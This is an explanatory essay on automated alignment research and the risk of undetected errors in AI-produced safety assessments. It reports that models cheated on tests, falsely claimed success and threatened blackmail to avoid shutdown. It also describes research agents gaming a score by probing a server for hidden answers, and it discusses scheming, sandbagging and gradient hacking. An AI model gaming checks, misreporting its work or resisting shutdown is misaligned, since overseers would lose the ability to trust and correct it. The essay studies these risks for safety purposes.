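# Automated alignment research and the risk of undetected AI mistakes

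## What automated alignment research is, and how mistakes differ from sabotage

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A model that deceives its users is misaligned, and so is one that helps a stranger get round its safety rules. Alignment researchers develop training methods that prevent such behaviour and tests that reveal it. AI developers have begun to hand parts of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks by writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Automated alignment research is alignment research in which such agents do most of the work.

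In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would remove ten known faults from language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the faults significantly. Benchmarks fixed in advance measured whether a method worked, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agents' reasoning. Much alignment research has no such benchmark, so a person has to read the work and judge whether it is right, and that person can be wrong.

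In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that this could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model that they sincerely believe is safe. They say this could happen even if no agent sabotages anything, because ordinary mistakes are enough if reviewers don't catch them.

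### Why developers want to automate the work

The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use capable AI systems to build more capable ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely work with to get better at handling the next, more capable systems. In Carlsmith's worst scenarios, the capabilities loop runs on fast and plentiful AI labour while the safety loop depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. The humans then run out of time unless making AI safe turns out to need little work or developers hold capabilities back. Carlsmith also favours holding capabilities back, but he doubts that the world will manage a long global pause. If the pause is short, a great deal depends on whether AI can do the safety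 research.

Nobody yet knows which of the two loops is moving faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep pace with automation. They propose metrics for finding out.

### The proposal from 2022 to 2025

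Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known version of the idea in 2022. He suggested that researchers first aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a software business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Here the product is an AI system aligned enough and capable enough to help align its more capable successors. People would then not have to work out on their own how to align an arbitrarily powerful AI.

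Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If people can recognise good research more easily than they can produce it, they can have agents do the research and judge the results themselves. Bowkis and colleagues deny that human judgement is good enough for some of the tasks that matter most.

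OpenAI turned the idea into a programme a year later. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems.

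Developers align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and in its announcement OpenAI expected that they would be unable to do so for systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and to study how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks that they cannot. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to find out whether its methods would detect them. Three years later, AI-assisted evaluation and generalisation from easier tasks are still the leading approaches according to Bowkis and colleagues, who regard both as still unsolved.

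Carlsmith's 2025 essay sets the target as AI labour that can safely do all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is the right target even for someone who thinks humans could solve the whole alignment problem unaided, because an aligned AI researcher of that level is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If humans can build the superintelligence, they can also build the researcher, but they might be able to build only the researcher.

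Carlsmith also distinguishes this milestone from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer meaningfully help ensure the safety or quality of the research. An expert-level automated researcher could still work under human review. He thinks the plan has "a real shot". He is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and he would use large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking other research.

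### How much research laboratories now delegate

Anthropic published figures on its own research and development in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not operate fully autonomously in any measured area. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

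Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveats about these numbers, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26% also covers all of the company's AI research and development, most of which is not alignment research. As a rough indication for safety, Anthropic reported that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. The larger share in AI-driven research suggests that Anthropic is delegating safety work to AI as well as capabilities work. Computing power is a poor measure of safety research, though, because some of that research depends more on human expertise.

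METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's findings that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Humans remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

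Human attention is already scarce where AI agents produce the most work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### From Agent N to Agent N+1

To reason about where this leads, Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N is the current one and Agent N+1 is its successor. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1 and on evidence about whether the techniques have worked. From that evidence the programme produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

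P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

that is, the probability, given everything the research has found, that the new agent is not scheming. An agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

A good assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often such statements turn out true. If a developer puts the probability of safety at 99% for each of many models, about 99 in every 100 of them should be safe. An assessment that shows low risk without being calibrated is dangerous because the developer will act on it.

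The assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe), a risk report, a collection of experimental results, or the judgement of one person or one AI.

The plan is a bootstrapping process that assumes the first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for the current agent to handle the extra research that its successor requires. Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, whoever assesses it must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. An agent that passes the test for scheming could still be unfit for the job if nobody can tell whether its research is good.

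In the early stage of automation, agents improve scores on safety metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while humans choose the research directions and put the assessment together. Anthropic's figures fit this stage. Later, agents propose new metrics and new lines of research, and they increasingly write the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare humans at that later stage to a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

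Even in the early stage, agents make decisions that affect the evidence humans later weigh. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the result.

### Three ways for the programme to fail

If the original assessment of the first agent was wrong, the agent might be scheming. It could then sabotage the research on its successors, and the failures would multiply. Most discussions of AI deception focus on this danger.

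Or the agents and the humans might find no way to align Agent N+1. The research would then have failed, but the developer would know that it had no solution and could decline to deploy the agent. Carlsmith describes a related condition, cluelessness, in which people cannot tell what to think about an AI's output. Cluelessness is also visible, as long as people admit it.

The remaining possibility is undetected systematic error. The research looks compelling and the assessed risk is low, but the individual results, or the way people combined them, contain a serious mistake that nobody has found. As a result, the developer is confident that Agent N+1 is aligned when it is misaligned. The errors are systematic in that they recur in the same direction, so more research of the same kind does not average them out.

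Sabotage can also create false confidence if the saboteur hides it well. But sabotage requires an agent with a hidden objective, and a developer with good evidence that its agents have none may feel justified in trusting their research. Undetected error is the only one of the three failures that leaves people wrongly confident even without a saboteur. Bowkis and colleagues therefore set the other two aside and examine the risk that remains.

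Carlsmith points out that such an error can do more harm in alignment research than elsewhere. If reward hacking (earning a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend) puts a bug into capabilities research, a training run fails and the developer tries again. There may be no second attempt if it puts a critical flaw into a safety case. He is somewhat reassured that unreliable AI work also slows capabilities research, so developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it. But they might not fix it until systems are much more powerful than today's and more likely to scheme.

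### Honest error, work shaped to please, and scheming

An agent can produce bad research even if it is intent-aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what its operators want. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file's name, it can tell that it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't scheming. The agent meant no harm, but it made a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make and that a human reviewer might not think to look for.

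Bad research can also come from an agent that shapes its work to look good or to score well. Carlsmith's examples are sycophancy, which in research means content that plays to the biases of whoever evaluates it, and reward hacking, as when an agent bypasses the automatic tests on its code instead of writing code that passes them. Current models do this under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An agent can't succeed honestly at an impossible task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary research, but they do show that a model can misreport its work without any long-term plan.

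A scheming agent may deliberately place errors where it expects reviewers not to look. It may also sandbag, which means holding back good research that it could have done. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between mistakes and sabotage with a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may be thorough enough to catch innocent bugs but still miss bugs that the employee is trying to hide. It may be enough if the manager has separate grounds for believing that the employee is hiding nothing.

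Bowkis and colleagues give a reason for developers to worry about mistakes even after ruling out scheming, despite what the example suggests. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. After enough of this training, the remaining innocent bugs may be nearly as hard to find as deliberately hidden ones.

Their argument excludes only scheming, and their definition of scheming explicitly does not cover isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking. The argument therefore applies both to honest mistakes and to work shaped to win approval. A narrower question is whether an intent-aligned agent, one that is trying to do what its operators want, could still lead them to a false conclusion about safety. That question concerns only honest mistakes. Evidence of cheating does not settle it, because a model that lies about having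 finished a task is not trying to do what its operators want.

Honest error can be hard to distinguish in practice from work shaped for approval. Suppose human reviewers share a blind spot and developers train an agent on work those reviewers approved. The agent may reproduce the flawed reasoning without trying to please anyone, because it learned that good research looks like this. Its paper could be identical to one from an agent that had noticed the flaw and kept quiet.

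### The argument in outline

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without any scheming, though they do not estimate how likely that is. A developer needs an overall assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk, and producing one involves judgements that have no clear test of success and on which people are systematically unreliable. For example, researchers must judge how much a measurable stand-in for alignment, such as a score on an honesty test, reveals about how a powerful model will behave when it could do serious harm. They must also combine many results whose uncertainties are linked because the studies share assumptions and the agents share training. Ten sound papers that rest on one doubtful premise are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Human researchers make such mistakes too,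 but agents' mistakes are probably harder to spot. Training selects for work that reviewers approve, agents make unfamiliar mistakes, their outputs are more alike and far more numerous, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. Other sciences correct errors of judgement through repeated trials, but in alignment the decisive trial is deployment, and if the assessment was too optimistic, the harm may come before the correction. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and training them on human approval cannot ensure that, because people can approve work that is wrong. Developers can train agents on easier tasks and trust the skill to carry over, or split the hard judgements into parts that people can check, but neither method yet works well enough to rely on.

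## Why results about alignment are hard to test

Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on the parts of alignment research that have no clear test of success. If all of this research were like writing software, reviewers could catch most of an agent's mistakes by running the code.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a theorem and, in alignment research, writing the code that asks a model a set of questions and records its answers.

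A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) gives examples from the supervision of AI systems: which of two chatbot replies is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long task. Each question has an answer, but the supervisor usually cannot look it up. Leike thought these questions were not yet too hard for paid human raters, but he expected that to change.

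Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few people could write down a rule for it. Similarly, people can often tell which of two chatbot replies is more offensive without being able to state a rule.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study that flaw. Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal and then show that their detector finds it. They must still decide what this implies about a far more capable model that might have acquired a hidden goal by itself. Even if the experiment is free of mistakes, the inference can still be wrong, because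 it depends on how alike the two models are.

Asking more judges does not help if most of them err in the same direction. As evidence that this happens, Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. They do not measure how often alignment researchers misjudge an experiment's relevance, which would require knowing the right answers. Carlsmith observes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. This disagreement shows that the task is fuzzy, but not that the experts share a bias.

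Fuzzy judgements also occur inside tasks that look crisp. A commenter on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) pointed out that an agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of such judgements, including what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report. A developer can't easily separate out these judgements and send only those to a human.

Most measurements of what agents can do use tasks that are easy to grade. According to *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, this biases benchmarks towards overestimating capability, and anecdotally, models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Similarly, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models oversell their work and play down problems mostly on harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. High benchmark scores are therefore weak grounds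 for trusting an agent with the parts of alignment research that are hard to grade.

### From an honesty test to an honest model

A developer could directly measure whether an advanced model is aligned only by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use measurable stand-ins, known as alignment proxies, such as scores on behavioural tests, signals from inside the model, and results from weaker and safer models. They then have to infer from these proxies whether the advanced model is aligned.

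Suppose that a model passes an honesty test and its developer concludes that it will be honest when deployed. The conclusion follows only if several other things are true:

- The test measures honesty. A model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the true one, and it can mislead people with true statements. A test that only compares answers with known facts will confuse honesty with knowledge.
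- The model did not recognise the test, or would have answered in the same way if it hadn't.
- The questions resemble the situations that the model will meet in deployment, including those in which a lie would help it achieve something.
- Training did not raise the score without making the model more honest. A measure often stops tracking the thing it stood for once people optimise for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.
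- The deployed model behaves like the tested one, even if the developer has since trained it further or given it new tools.

Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on these conditions. The probability that a model is honest, given that it passed, is

P(honest | pass) = P(pass | honest) × P(honest) / [P(pass | honest) × P(honest) + P(pass | dishonest) × P(dishonest)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be honest, and that honest models pass a test 95% of the time. If dishonest models pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability of honesty to 95%. If dishonest models can often recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, the same pass raises it only to about 54%. To measure how often dishonest models pass, researchers have to test models they know are dishonest. Those are mostly model organisms, which are made dishonest on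 purpose, so the developer again has to judge whether they resemble models that became dishonest by accident.

Researchers can investigate some of the conditions. Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, reports that the company saw early signs that its models recognised tests. To estimate how much this mattered, it used whitebox methods, which examine a model's internal workings. For Claude Opus 4.5, it found and removed a dataset that caused much of the problem. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, and Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in the scores. This is useful evidence on one condition, although it comes from the model's developer.

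Establishing that the test questions resemble deployment is harder. Engineers can record which situations their tests have reached, as in coverage-driven verification, but someone must first list the situations that matter. For a model more capable than any before it, that list may omit the dangerous ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse because more capable models could misbehave in more ways. For instance, a sufficiently advanced model might manipulate its own training, which is known as gradient hacking. The same gap between a proxy and the property it stands for appears when developers train agents on an easier task and hope the skill will carry over to the one they care about.

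### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Other researchers also work with proxies, but they can usually check them against the real outcome eventually. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin argues that alignment may lack this check. He wrote the note in April 2026 for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and says little in it is new. He also contributed substantially to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the note explains part of their reasoning but does not independently confirm it.

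Griffin starts from a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. A researcher who gives a new drug to a patient learns directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Every field has tasks at various points between these extremes.

Griffin thinks that research to make AI more economically productive can be tested in steps that become riskier gradually. A developer could first train a model to maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet, where bad trades lose no money. It could then move to a real wallet, where it might lose some. Finally, it could tell the model to maximise the valuation of a company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk. Even at the last step, an irresponsible company could probably try several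 times.

This kind of feedback also helps with fuzzy tasks. Nobody can say exactly what makes a good document on company culture, but its effects may eventually show up in profit. An idea for improving a model's capabilities may be hard to judge at first, but developers can eventually see whether it raises benchmark scores. Griffin argues that developers can collect this feedback without much danger, though he does not claim that automating capabilities research is safe, since the resulting system may be misaligned.

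A direct test of alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. Nobody can run that experiment and learn from it. The safe alternatives are indirect, and Griffin doubts that one of them, optimising research to look good to human evaluators, would be wise. Leike had made a similar point about individual tasks in his 2024 talk. People can often evaluate an answer by trying it, but he would not want to find out that way whether an agent's plan harms people.

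Alignment research on today's models gets some fairly safe and direct feedback. In 2025, models from several developers showed alarming behaviour in tests, including a willingness to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour by automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave in an invented scenario and a third judges the result. According to Leike, such harmful behaviour fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, after the company added some training data and prompts aimed at the problem. He calls auditing very imperfect but the best alignment metric available.

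An invented scenario is like Griffin's virtual wallet, and deploying a model that can do only limited damage is perhaps like the real one. The difficulty comes with models capable enough for a single failure to be catastrophic. Leike accepts that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel more like improving a test score they can't inspect or fully trust.

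According to Griffin, people disagree about whether such feedback will be enough because they disagree about how much experiments on current models reveal about superhuman ones, and about whether capabilities will advance smoothly or in jumps. A reader of Griffin's note replied that progress has so far been fast but continuous, with ever smaller gaps between releases, and found this reassuring. Small steps make each model a better guide to the next, but they help less if a small gain in capability lets a model do something dangerous that earlier models could not, such as hiding its behaviour from the tests.

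### How other sciences correct their mistakes

Science has progressed even though scientists often judge badly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 with forcing them to abandon this belief. Physicists did not need reliable judgement at the start, because they could keep testing and revising their theories. The delay in correcting the mistake was also harmless, because no lives depended on whether the aether existed.

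This process works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of psychology, citing *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects they found were on average about half as large. A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong, since chance or a difference in method can also explain it. Still, journals had reviewed and published all the original studies, and readers had no easy way to tell which ones would replicate.

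Bowkis and colleagues add that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise. Researchers may be unable to tell whether most alignment research at a given moment is right or wrong.

Alignment researchers have some advantages over psychologists and physicists. Carlsmith points out that they can examine and alter the inside of the systems they study, and can run experiments at the speed of a computer. Repeating an honesty test is usually much cheaper than repeating a psychology study. But even if the model gets the same score again, the score may still measure the wrong thing.

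One reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example of this from neuroscience. He had looked up how quickly certain neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) are reabsorbed after release, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both figures. But he believed the shorter one rested on a hidden assumption, apparently that a neurotransmitter has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. To find such an error, someone has to ask what the experiment measured. The reader expected some alignment experiments to contain the same kind of error, though he did not know which ones.

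### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research is no harder to evaluate than ordinary science. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Capabilities research has many such measures, for example how well a model predicts text from the internet. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests.

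In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzy, but people have a good record of answering them in fields like physics and biology. Carlsmith attributes this to constant contact with experimental results and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. He puts much alignment research in this category, including experiments showing that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Someone who doubts an interpretation of such a result can usually derive a new prediction from that interpretation and test it with another experiment.

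The remaining kind of research is conceptual. Experiments and formal methods do not help much when people must judge it, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, in which disagreements persist for a long time. Whether research is conceptual depends on how people can check it, regardless of how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity required new concepts, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

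He also expects that commercial pressure will improve evaluation. Companies want AI systems that can design products, plan business strategy and find treatments for cancer, and each involves work that is hard to judge. If the difficulties in biology resemble those in alignment, the methods companies develop for biology should also help alignment researchers.

Carlsmith sees limits to this reassurance besides the more serious consequences of an error in a safety case. Developers may automate capabilities research first and turn to biology only late in a period of very rapid progress, when little time remains for alignment. They may also get good fuzzy judgement only as a by-product of training a model on measurable tasks until it becomes generally capable. That could require much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme.

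He is most concerned about conceptual alignment research, which includes identifying new threats, planning overall strategy and writing safety cases. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an expert-level automated researcher mainly through empirical work, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that judging whether even that system is safe is partly a conceptual task, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree, though many of the experiments that go into the assessment may be normal science.

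Leike is less worried about fuzzy tasks. He acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on the hard ones in 2025, even though it focused its research on AI-assisted evaluation on them, but he argues that researchers can make many areas of alignment measurable and automate those. If agents lack good judgement about which ideas to pursue, developers could let them try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. This compensates for poor judgement about what to study, but researchers still wouldn't know whether a well-replicated result on today's models will hold for a more capable successor.

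The neuroscience example also raised a dispute about what people can verify. Carlsmith replied that if an AI proposed the hidden assumption as an explanation, scientists could probably test it. The reader answered that this works only when the AI proposes something. A researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but can't easily confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought capabilities research has the same problem, since nobody can be sure that an AI has suggested every useful idea. But an overlooked flaw in a safety assessment can do far more harm than an overlooked improvement.

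Another reader applied the comparison to whole programmes of research. Even if the individual steps are hard to judge, the reader argued, people can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue from AI or, later, by world production of chips and electricity, whereas they can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be mistaken. The reader concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the disadvantage. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought this very possible.

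## What happened when agents worked towards a measurable safety score

Two Anthropic studies in 2026 followed Leike's recommendation to make an area of alignment measurable and then automate it. In both, agents proposed training methods, tested them and received a numerical score for each attempt. These conditions should make undetected error less likely. The agents scored very well, but some of their methods worked only on the data they had used to develop them, and others worked only because the agent had bypassed the problem.

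### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future AI system smarter than they are. A good training method would get the strong model to use its existing knowledge instead of copying its teacher's mistakes.

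The agents' score was the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 65% right has recovered (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25 of the gap. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative score.

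Researchers can calculate this score only because they have the correct answers and hide them from the student. Nobody will have those answers when people supervise a model much smarter than themselves. A method from this experiment is therefore useful for alignment only if it also works where researchers can't calculate the score.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23.

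Wen and colleagues then set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on the same task. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment and a vague starting direction. The agents designed their own experiments and shared findings and code. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned only the score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a score of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

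The humans tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The result shows that agents can search a well-defined problem quickly and cheaply, but not how far two researchers would have got with the same freedom and time.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without the starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

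There is some evidence that the agents did not raise the score merely by adding more tricks. Their methods grew more complex as the score rose at first, but later the score kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. For this problem, at least, Leike was right that evaluation is easier than generation. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that are hard to verify.

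### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then applied two of the methods that agents had developed on the chat task to two new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging computer code. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much weaker for code.

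The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method failed to transfer. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the top-performing ideas, and identify it as a method that scored 0.78 on the chat task. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

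Wen and colleagues tried a method that starts by asking the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. A statistical model then estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and the student trains on corrected labels. On the commercial data, Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect their way of asking was too simple, since they tried only a one-word choice between A and B. A single attempt can't show whether the method depended on the small models or they applied it badly. They do conclude that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

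### Overfitting and gaming

Overfitting means fitting a method so closely to the data used to develop it that it works less well on other data. An agent can overfit while honestly trying to solve the problem. This is probably what happened with the method that failed on code, since nothing suggests that its agent bypassed the task. The method worked for chat but depended on a condition that code did not meet.

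The experiment's design also encouraged overfitting. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test questions into a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between methods. The final score on such data is likely to be too high even if nobody cheats.

The agents also gamed the score in several ways:

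- They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values, kept the copy with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- They extracted correct answers from the server. An agent would change its prediction for one test question, leave the rest alone and see whether the score rose. It did this for the five questions about which it was least certain.
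- On the code task, they wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. This needed neither the teacher nor the student.
- On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- They grouped code samples by the model that had written them and worked out which models' code was more often right.

The first three are clearly gaming. The last two are harder to classify because a researcher might find such a pattern in good faith, and the pattern does predict the correct answers. Wen and colleagues count them as reward hacking too. Researchers can't learn how to supervise a smarter model from a method that ignores the teacher, and someone who saw only the score would draw the same false conclusion whether or not the agent meant to game it.

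Testing on a different set of questions did not always expose these shortcuts. For mathematics, the researchers developed methods on one collection of problems and also tested them on problems from the AIME, an American competition. Methods that relied on patterns in the data still scored well on the AIME problems, presumably because both collections shared those patterns.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. The main result comes from the chat task because that task was harder to game. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

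### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), applied this lesson to faults that a deployed model might have. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. This is the first version of the paper, which was later retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

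For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any of its results. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another reviewer checked that the paper matched the code. If both approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored it.

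Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer use the April trick of changing one prediction at a time to discover the answers. The evaluator also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the operating system prevented them from reading its data.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed, calculated as (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score). Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If a method fails to improve any one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

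| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
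| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

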